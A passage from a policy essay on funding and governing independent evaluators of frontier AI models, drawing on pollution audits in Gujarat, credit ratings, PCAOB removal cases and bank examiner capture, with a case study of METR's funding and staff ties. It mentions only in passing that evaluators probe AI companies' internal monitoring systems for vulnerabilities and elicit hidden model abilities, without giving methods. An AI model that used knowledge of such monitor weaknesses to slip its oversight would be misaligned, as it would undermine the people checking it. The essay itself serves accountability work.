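A regulator could change that result by repeating some of the verifier's tests. If this raised the chance of discovery to 25%, the expected penalty would be $2.5 million and cheating would no longer pay. Without the repeated tests, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million, which a small nonprofit does not have. The regulator could also stop the company from choosing its verifier. An honest report would then cost the verifier almost nothing, so even a small chance of discovery would deter cheating.

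For AI verifiers, p is probably low now, since nobody routinely repeats their tests and a dangerous ability they missed may never appear. The penalty is uncertain too, because few verifiers hold a licence that anyone could revoke. The formula doesn't account for the many people who test AI models and care more about the truth than about fees, or for verifiers who pass a bad model because they share the company's view of it.

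### Payment by the company being checked

The audited party normally pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) surveyed audit markets in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, and in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

The best-known failure is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. A ban on consulting would have removed the fees that people often blame, but Enron would still have paid Andersen an audit fee nearly as large.

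Enron also shows a limit of the formula. The $52 million it paid Andersen was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm, so Andersen as a whole had far more to lose than to gain. But the partners who handled the account depended on keeping the client for their standing. A verifier should therefore never tie its assessors' pay or promotion to whether a company renews its contract.

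Credit ratings offer more systematic evidence. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower issuing the debt usually pays for the grade. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other, and their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold in slices. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Neither study assigned payers at random, so other differences between the agencies or teams may explain part of the results.

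In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings up front. This made it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee after seeing a poor rating, but the issuer could still take its next bond to another agency.

Anthropic adopted the auditee-pays model in September 2026, when it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although it said in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better and that neither was available yet. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a critical report could damage a relationship that Accenture relies on for its other business.

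A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. Its operational dependence is harder to judge because outsiders cannot easily tell how much of its work now relies on Claude.

A company that pays its own verifier can still give up some control by paying in advance, signing for several years, publishing the terms, and letting independent directors choose the verifier instead of the managers whose work is under examination. But the contract will eventually come up for renewal.

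### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The strongest evidence on changing who pays the verifier comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, a court-ordered scheme required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

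Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They randomly divided 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions into two nearly equal groups and followed them through the 2009 and 2010 audits.

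| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Back-checks | None until late in the second year, and then only for research | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors, rising to 52,500 for the most accurate half |

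Auditors at the control plants misreported on a large scale. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but back-checks found that only 41% were. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just inside the limit, where they would attract little attention. Almost three-quarters of their particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

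The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully at the treatment plants, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. Some misreporting remained at the treatment plants, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

About six months after the last audits, the treatment plants were polluting less than the control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average). That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty control plants, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution.

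Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up much, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest audits reduced pollution where a plant expected the regulator to act on them. An AI verifier's reports will probably change little if nobody acts on the unfavorable ones.

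Duflo and colleagues could not tell which part of the package made auditors report more accurately. They applied every part to the same plants because the sample was too small to test each one separately. Two findings offer clues, though neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution at the treatment plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. Auditors who had recently undergone a back-check also reported more accurately at control plants, where they had not expected one.

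The parts probably also depend on each other. If nobody checks the auditor's work, the auditor can take a higher fee and still make up readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins business, and back-checks have to outweigh that incentive. Even with random assignment, the old fee would not have covered the cost of the measurements. The experiment therefore gives little support to a scheme that copies only one feature, such as a pooled fund that still lets each AI company choose its verifier.

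The results may carry over only partly to AI. A second technician can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment a few days later, but there is no equally established way to measure a model's dangerous abilities. Gujarat had more than thirty audit firms to assign, while only a few bodies can examine a frontier model, and some of them specialise in one kind of risk. A new verifier also needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where such learning is expensive, as it is in financial auditing.

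An AI scheme could assign a lead verifier for two or three years and have a second team repeat a random sample of its tests. It would also have to guard against the second team starting to collude with the lead verifier, a danger that two years in Gujarat were too short to reveal.

### A levy on AI developers

The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not show who would fund one permanently. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to do so through an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. The fund would then select and pay the assessors.

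An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and decide which assessors qualify. Assessors would rotate after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding.

This would stop a company's opinion of a report from affecting the assessor's next contract. But the companies would join voluntarily, and one that disliked the results could leave, as the publisher of the *Daily Express* left the Press Complaints Commission. The Forum's role is also a risk because it would give the industry early influence over the fund. A compulsory levy, paid to a fund whose board the companies do not appoint, would deal with both problems.

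Such a levy could be very small. Estimates from January 2026 put the cost of an AAL-1 audit at about $300,000 to $600,000 and of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. At that rate, their combined revenue is about $108 billion a year. The table covers the case in which these two companies alone pay for yearly checks on five leading developers.

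| Yearly programme for five developers | Total cost | Share of the two companies' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 audits | $1.5 million to $3 million | 0.001% to 0.003% |
| AAL-2 audits at $1 million each | $5 million | 0.005% |
| AAL-2 audits at $10 million each | $50 million | 0.05% |
| Embedded evaluators at $200 million per company | $1 billion | 0.9% |

The last row spreads the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest with Accenture over five years. That row's figure may well be too high, since the $1 billion could cover more than evaluation. Even if an AAL-2 audit cost ten times the January minimum, the programme would cost only 46 cents per $1,000 of revenue, and contributions from Google and Meta would reduce that. Back-checks on a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, would add perhaps a fifth to the cost. Cost is therefore a poor reason for letting companies choose and pay their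 own verifiers, and the shortage of qualified people is a much more serious constraint.

If the levy is based on revenue or capital spending, the fund grows with the industry, so a verifier that recommends halting a model is in effect recommending a cut in its own future budget. A levy on capital spending would also let a company that rents its computing power instead of building data centres pay relatively little. It would be better to charge each developer above a certain size the cost of its own assigned audit, plus a share of the cost of the back-checks. The bill would then depend on the work required, and the company would still have no say in who did it.

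The law should also send the money straight to the fund, because ministers could hold back a levy that passed through the treasury, as British ministers held back section 40. The fund's board would be an obvious target for influence because it would decide which verifiers got work. The independence tests for verifiers should therefore apply to the fund as well.

### Government, insurers and customers

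A government that pays the verifier gains influence over it, but the terms of the grant can limit this. The German Press Council keeps ministers out of its appointments despite receiving a state grant. A law for an AI verifier could do the same, and could also set the grant for several years at a time so that officials have fewer chances to threaten cuts. Relying on one government for most of the budget would still be unwise, because a new parliament can repeal a grant, and a verifier that had used the money to hire fifty people would be under pressure long before any vote.

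Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy, because they pay when a product they cover causes harm. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, part of the family of organisations that now inspects vehicles and certifies medical devices. AI insurers could similarly offer lower premiums to companies that pass an outside assessment.

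But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care whether a catastrophe costs ten times what it could pay or a thousand times. It also has no reason to investigate harms for which nobody can sue. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks may be too widespread for ordinary insurance, and want liability laws that make clear who is responsible. Insurers may also prefer to leave the market. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover for those risks in public contracts. Without such a requirement, an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to pay a verifier. An insurer that does pay may keep the findings to itself, since they would help its competitors set their prices.

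Customers want to know about a product's faults before they buy it, much as investors want honest ratings. But once a verifier publishes a report, people who did not pay can read it too, so each customer has a reason to wait for another to pay. The verifier could sell its reports only to subscribers, but then the public would learn nothing. Customers who have already built their business on a model may also not welcome bad news about it. And a verifier that gets most of its income from one customer is vulnerable if that customer leaves, as US fact-checkers found in 2025 when Meta ended the programme that paid them.

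The people most at risk from an AI model may not be its customers. For example, a victim of a biological attack planned with a model's help may never have used the model. Insurers and customers can pay for useful checks on reliability and ordinary product harm, but checks on the most serious risks need a payer with broader interests.

### Donors and the case of METR

Philanthropy has filled much of the gap so far. Donors can pay for work that no company wants, but there are few large donors and their grants are irregular. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests AI safety methods, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The drop may only reflect the timing of grants. Redwood spent its reserves to keep operating, but a group without reserves might have closed.

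Several AI research groups rely heavily on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is funded mainly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, including a single grant of $22.7 million. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, has to keep one organisation persuaded of its value, but it publishes the amounts, so readers can see that dependence.

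METR has tried to avoid depending on AI companies or on a single donor. It states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it lists among its supporters the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. At the January minimum, that would pay for annual AAL-2 audits of five developers for fourteen years. Donors can already fund a modest programme, so the case for a levy is mostly about independence and permanence.

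No company pays METR a fee, but the companies it assesses give it large numbers of free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use of their models. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It discloses this but doesn't say how much the tokens are worth. If a company withdrew them, METR would have to pay for the same usage or do less research, so B is above zero for METR.

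METR's rule on donations has become stricter. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

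Critics think this does not go far enough, because some philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from people who invested in AI companies. In a social media post, Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on Good Ventures, which he said held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, and that METR was therefore on Anthropic's payroll. The public record does not support this. METR's list of donors names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which is critical of the field's funding, reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and that METR then deliberately moved away from that source. But METR's list ends with "many others" and gives no amounts, so it cannot fully settle the question.

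A narrower version of the criticism is correct, because METR has taken money from an Anthropic investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant from Tallinn of $120,000, plus up to $428,000 in matching pledges. Even the full amount would be less than 1% of the $71 million that METR raised in 2026, so METR could easily afford to lose it. METR also takes money from pooled philanthropic funds, whose original donors are harder to trace.

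Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that conflicts of interest extend beyond any single donor. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He suggests that few people would call oil inspectors independent if they had the same connections to oil companies. He also applies the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks the answer may be yes for much of the field, whatever people's intentions. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, citing METR's social ties to AI companies, its small staff, and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement.

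METR's test is a good one, and Bak-Coleman is right that appearances matter for a body that is useful only if people trust it. It is less clear whether the money changes METR's findings. A donor with Anthropic shares might gain from a lenient report, but people who give to AI safety groups presumably fear an accident, which would also lower the value of those shares. Under the formula, the question is whether such a donor would stop giving after a harsh report, and none of these critics has given an example of this happening.

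Some evidence points the other way. SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety and is funded mainly by Tallinn, has lowered Anthropic's score three times, though Anthropic still consistently ranks first. METR has published accounts of vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is only moderately reassuring, because published criticism can't show what an evaluator left unexamined.

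The problem could soon grow, because Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates could come to $37.8 billion. METR's rule would prevent it from accepting a donation from a co-founder. It is less clear whether the rule covers a grant from a foundation that a co-founder funded but did not run, and METR should decide this before it is offered such a grant.

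It could also make several changes without waiting for a legislature. It could publish the size of each large donation, as Epoch AI does, and say which of its major donors hold shares in companies it assesses. It could limit how much of its budget comes from those donors. It could also state the market value of the free tokens it receives and begin paying for them, starting with those it uses to assess the company that supplies them.

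## Choosing the board and staff

A verifier with secure funding can still lose its independence if a minister can dismiss its directors, or if its staff hope to work for the companies they check. The founders should settle the rules for the board first, because the directors hire the staff and decide what the verifier publishes.

### Appointing directors and setting their terms

No single person or body should choose most of the directors. For Denmark's press council, the minister can appoint only people whom others have nominated. Similarly, a supreme court, a national academy of sciences, an auditors' professional body and a consumer group could each nominate directors of an AI verifier, and neither ministers nor AI companies would get a seat. Appointments would take longer, and a nominating body might reward a loyal member instead of finding a capable one. Many private nonprofits let directors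 choose their successors. That keeps ministers and companies out, but the board can gradually fill with people who share one outlook.

Few directors need to be experts on AI. Their main tasks are to read contracts, spot conflicts of interest and back staff who come under pressure. Retired judges, accident investigators and auditors can do all three, and one or two directors with technical experience can question the staff about their tests. The shortage of AI evaluators is therefore a poor reason to fill the board with people from AI companies.

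Long, staggered terms slow down anyone who wants to take over the board. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of US public companies, has five members on staggered five-year terms, so one seat should fall vacant each year. An appointer who wants a friendly majority and cannot dismiss anyone has to wait more than two years for the third vacancy. With nine directors on staggered nine-year terms, the wait for the fifth vacancy is more than four years, longer than a US presidential term. If terms cannot be renewed, directors nearing the end of theirs also have no reason to please the appointer, but the board loses its longest-serving member every year.

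Staggered terms work only if someone fills each seat on time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In 2017 the SEC's chair, Jay Clayton, used expired terms to install five new members at once, according to Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* (2025). An AI verifier could prevent this by letting the remaining directors fill any seat left empty for three months.

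### Removing directors

Directors are usually protected by a rule that they can be removed only "for cause", which means that whoever dismisses them must show a reason listed in the rules. US federal law typically lists "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A private verifier can write similar grounds into its founding document, require a two-thirds vote of the other directors, and let the dismissed director appeal to an arbitrator. The drawback is that a mediocre director will usually stay until the term ends.

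Members of a body created by US federal law can no longer count on protection from dismissal without cause. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to give this protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress gave similar protection to dozens of other commissions. Members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had two layers of it, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could dismiss them only for good cause, and the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause.

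The Supreme Court's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) ended that arrangement. After the PCAOB criticised a Nevada accounting firm and opened an investigation into it, the firm and a group it belonged to sued, arguing that the PCAOB was unconstitutional. The Court held that two layers of protection from dismissal left the president unable to hold anyone responsible for what the PCAOB did. It struck out only the board members' protection, so the PCAOB kept its powers but the SEC could dismiss its members at will. Companies under examination by a federal AI verifier could likewise challenge the verifier's constitutionality rather than its findings.

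New SEC chairs have used the ruling to replace the PCAOB's leaders. Gary Gensler fired the PCAOB's chair in 2021 and told the other members that they could reapply for their seats. In 2025 Paul Atkins asked the next chair, Erica Williams, to resign. The SEC replaced her with a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms that the PCAOB inspects (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). Richard Chambers, a former head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, told CFO Brew (2026) that firing PCAOB members was almost "a rite of passage for each new SEC chair".

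The PCAOB's policy changed with its board members. Under the chair whom Gensler fired, enforcement sanctions fell and the board closed its two advisory groups. Under Williams, it imposed larger penalties and updated a record seven standards in three years. The accounting analyst Jack Ciesielski complained to Bloomberg Government that the PCAOB cannot build institutional memory with "amnesia every four years". An AI verifier with the same turnover would have trouble applying one standard to several generations of models.

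The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) went much further. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him, six to three. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and the Court counted all of these as executive power. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for the observation that a body with no executive power may fall outside the rule.

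On the same day, the Court upheld protection from removal without cause for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". The three dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI agency would have no comparable tradition. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials appointed by an agency head, so it is unclear whether a federal verifier's chief examiner could have more job security than its directors.

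### What Congress can still do

If a federal verifier could license auditors, fine companies or order them to admit inspectors, the president could probably dismiss its directors for any reason, including a finding that embarrassed him or a company he favoured. Calling the verifier a private organisation would not change this. Congress set up the PCAOB as a nonprofit corporation, which let it pay far more than government salaries, but both sides in the 2010 case agreed that it was "part of the Government" for constitutional purposes. Under an earlier ruling, a corporation generally counts as part of the government if a special law creates it to pursue government aims and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

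Congress could instead create a body that only tests models and reports to Congress. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own work. But such a body might lose its protection from presidential control if it gained the power to make companies cooperate. It would also depend on legislators, and the Court observed that officials free of the president often become more subservient to Congress.

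The Congressional Research Service lists other ways to limit a president's influence, such as requiring the Senate to approve appointments or requiring a supermajority or a quorum (a minimum number of members) before an agency can act. A quorum rule could easily backfire. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed one of its members, and a president could also keep an AI verifier from acting by leaving its seats empty.

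*Slaughter* therefore strengthens the case for founding the verifier privately and placing any legal duty on the AI companies. The president could tell an agency to stop enforcing that duty, but he could not fire the people who write the reports. The ruling concerns only the federal executive, so a state could still protect the directors of a verifier it created from being fired, if its constitution allowed that.

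If Congress insists on a federal verifier, it should state in the law what happens if a court strikes down the directors' protection from removal. Courts normally remove the invalid clause and keep the rest, as they did with the PCAOB, so if Congress would rather have no verifier than one the president controls, it must say so explicitly.

### What happened to examiners inside banks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent when he promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. These resident examiners work for a bank regulator but have desks in the bank's offices, and the law requires the bank to give them the information they ask for. Their record is the best available evidence of how spending years inside a company affects the people who are supposed to check it.

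After the financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked Columbia University professor David Beim why the bank's examiners had not seen it coming. The news organisation ProPublica reports that Beim had unlimited access in 2009 and that his team interviewed dozens of employees. He described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses and managers who watered down findings in search of consensus. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused.

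In his 27-page report, Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts, even disruptive ones, and grading employees on their willingness to contradict the boss. Dudley thanked him, and Beim heard nothing more about it. The report became public only in 2011, when a commission investigating the crisis released it with hundreds of other documents.

The New York Fed did start to hire experts. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance. The Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs in late 2011, where she worried about what she saw and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In January 2012 her team examined a deal in which Goldman took temporary ownership of some of a Spanish bank's shares, which helped that bank look financially stronger. The team's leader, Michael Silva, called the deal "legal but shady" and said he wanted to keep Goldman nervous. But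 when the team met Goldman, it did not press its main question. One examiner worried afterwards that hard questions would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals, although the law already required Goldman to answer.

Segarra also spent nearly seven months examining whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it had none that met the Fed's guidance, and the specialists stationed at other banks agreed. Silva then found a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct and spent a 40-minute meeting urging her to change her conclusion. She refused, but said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted it. He fired her a week later.

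The New York Fed maintains it fired Segarra only for poor performance, and Goldman says she was wrong about the policy. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right, because the facts did not fit the law she had sued under. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and the recordings partly support them. But two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code of conduct would not have met the Fed's guidance. Beim had also described the same deference before Segarra arrived, so her account does not rest on her word alone.

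In the recordings, the pressure on Segarra comes from her own superiors, not Goldman, so rules about gifts and shareholdings would not have helped her. An AI verifier should let assessors submit their findings in writing, let managers overrule a finding if they give reasons, and keep both versions where the board can read them. The board should review any dismissal that follows such a dispute.

Segarra answered both to specialist managers at the New York Fed and to Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman. Evaluators inside an AI company should report only to someone who works elsewhere, because a team leader based at the company has to get along with it every day.

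Regulators have resisted keeping this kind of record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made nine recommendations about capture to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another bank regulator. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* records that the OCC agreed with one and disagreed with five. American Banker's *OCC needs better processes for avoiding regulatory capture* reports that GAO wanted better documentation, but the OCC replied that keeping early drafts of some findings "serves little purpose". An early draft would have been very useful evidence in Segarra's case. More recently, GAO found that the OCC's procedures include recording disagreements between examiners and their supervisors.

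### Rules for staff

Each rule in the table excludes some qualified people or makes the job less attractive. This matters more in AI than in banking because there are so few AI evaluators.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs when experts are few |
|---|---|---|
| No shares in any AI developer, for staff or their partners | Profit from a kind report on one company or a harsh report on its rival | Former employees may have to give up valuable stock that they cannot easily sell |
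| No work on a former employer for two years | Staff judging their own past work or that of recent colleagues | The team loses those who know the company's systems best |
| No job at a company within a year of assessing it | Softer reports in the hope of an offer | Recruits may stay away unless the verifier pays them while they wait |
| No work on a company where a partner, relative, housemate or close friend has a job | Reluctance to damage that person's career | A small team may lose several members, and the questions are intrusive |
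| Reassignment every two years | Loyalty that grows with daily contact | New staff need months to learn the systems, and may bring a rival's secrets with them |
| Offices away from AI company staff | Casual pressure and careless disclosure | Staff hear less about new techniques |

Managers who control an assessor's pay or promotion should follow the same rules as the assessor. Someone also has to check the declarations. American Banker reports that gaps in the OCC's data kept it from applying its own policy on conflicts when it chose examination teams.

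The Federal Reserve and the OCC rotate the officials who manage large banks' cases about every five years, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had no such requirement, and GAO advised that rotation could limit close relationships between its case managers and bank executives. Five years seems too long for AI, because a company may release several generations of models in that time. But the supervisor who spoke to Beim saw capture within three weeks, and no rotation schedule can be that fast, so some of the people who review a finding should never have worked inside the company.

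Rotation also requires spare staff. A verifier with six people inside each of three companies, each serving two years, has to find nine replacements a year. It could move people between companies, but the companies compete, and each would worry about its secrets leaking. A few months of back-checks or public research between postings would reduce that risk but require more staff.

Shared offices are easier to avoid. Beim thought that some of the deference he found came from a natural wish to stay on good terms with people one sees every day. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that the OCC once planned to move its examiners out of large banks' offices, but its head, Joseph Otting, dropped the plan. Evaluators who need to watch a company's systems continuously cannot stay away entirely, but they can have their permanent desks elsewhere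 and write their reports there.

### Moves between verifiers and companies

Research suggests that staff moves from regulators to the companies they regulated can make regulators stricter, although such moves look suspicious. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced the careers of US bank regulators through published CVs. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which fits the idea that employers were paying for knowledge of complicated rules. If regulators had been trading leniency for jobs, more should have left when enforcement was lax.

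deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found something similar in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, which followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On average, the results suggested that lawyers with an eye on private jobs enforced the law more aggressively to show off their skill. In some isolated conditions the results looked more like lawyers seeking favour.

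*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. It reports that these analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not the ratings of other companies.

The difference probably depends on who the next employer is. SEC lawyers often join law firms, which value a reputation for toughness, while the credit analysts joined the companies they had been grading. An AI evaluator's most likely private employer is an AI company, so the credit analysts are the closer comparison. Since the analysts favoured only their future employers, a verifier can use a narrow rule. It should bar staff from joining a company they recently assessed, and take them off any work on a company as soon as they discuss a job there. Banning them from the whole industry would drive away recruits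 for little extra protection. US law similarly bars senior bank examiners for one year from working for a bank they recently oversaw.

### METR's staff and their ties to AI companies

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges quotes both disclosures and praises METR's candour, but argues that they understate the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and so might one whose managers had such a history with the audited firm's managers. Gyges thinks the same standard would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

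One of the closer ties that Gyges lists is through Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and he used to run the charity that funded METR's predecessor. These facts show how small the field is, but not that anyone now assessing Anthropic has a close personal relationship there. METR's disclosure does not settle that either, because "some METR staff" could mean people who never assess Anthropic.

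Gyges also thinks METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic's October announcement gave six METR staff employee-like access. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, says each of the largest US banks has hundreds of examiners. The figure is anecdotal, and the institute has an interest in making supervision look heavy, but even a tenth of that number would be well above six. A few people can still answer a narrow question. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on their own, though they called the work relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Six people cannot monitor a whole company, and if two had to step aside because of friendships, the team would lose a third of its capacity.

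Amodei cites bank examiners as a precedent, and Gyges contrasts METR with bank regulators, who work for the government and have legal authority. The New York Fed's examiners had the same status and authority, but Beim found that some still became deferential to the banks, which weakens both arguments.

METR's published work shows that its ties have not silenced it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. This is real evidence of independence, although METR agreed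 with Anthropic on the most important question, whether the catastrophic risks were low. Anyone who suspects that friendship affects METR's judgment would want people without such ties to check that conclusion.

METR's defenders can reply that only people close to the field can do the work, which is largely true for some tasks. Drawing out a model's hidden abilities or attacking a company's internal monitors takes recent experience with such systems, and most people who have it know someone at an AI company. But an evaluator with friends at Anthropic may have none at Google, and METR can assign staff accordingly. Other tasks don't require that experience. An experienced auditor or accident investigator could check whether a company followed its release rule, with a technical colleague to explain the tests.

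METR could therefore hire some senior people from outside AI and give them the final say on conflicts of interest. It could move out of Constellation, or at least keep those who assess a company away from that company's staff. Each report could state how many of its assessors had worked for the company or had a close relationship with someone there, without naming them. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. METR should do this, choosing a firm that does no work for the AI companies METR assesses.

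## Certifying verifiers through their peers, with lessons from fact-checker networks

A verifier can write strict rules about shares, jobs and friendships and then ignore them, so someone outside has to check that it follows them. Fact-checkers have mostly done this for one another. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) is a unit of the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit in Florida that trains journalists. Since 2016 it has certified organisations that follow its code of principles, and it calls them signatories.

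### How a fact-checker joins the IFCN

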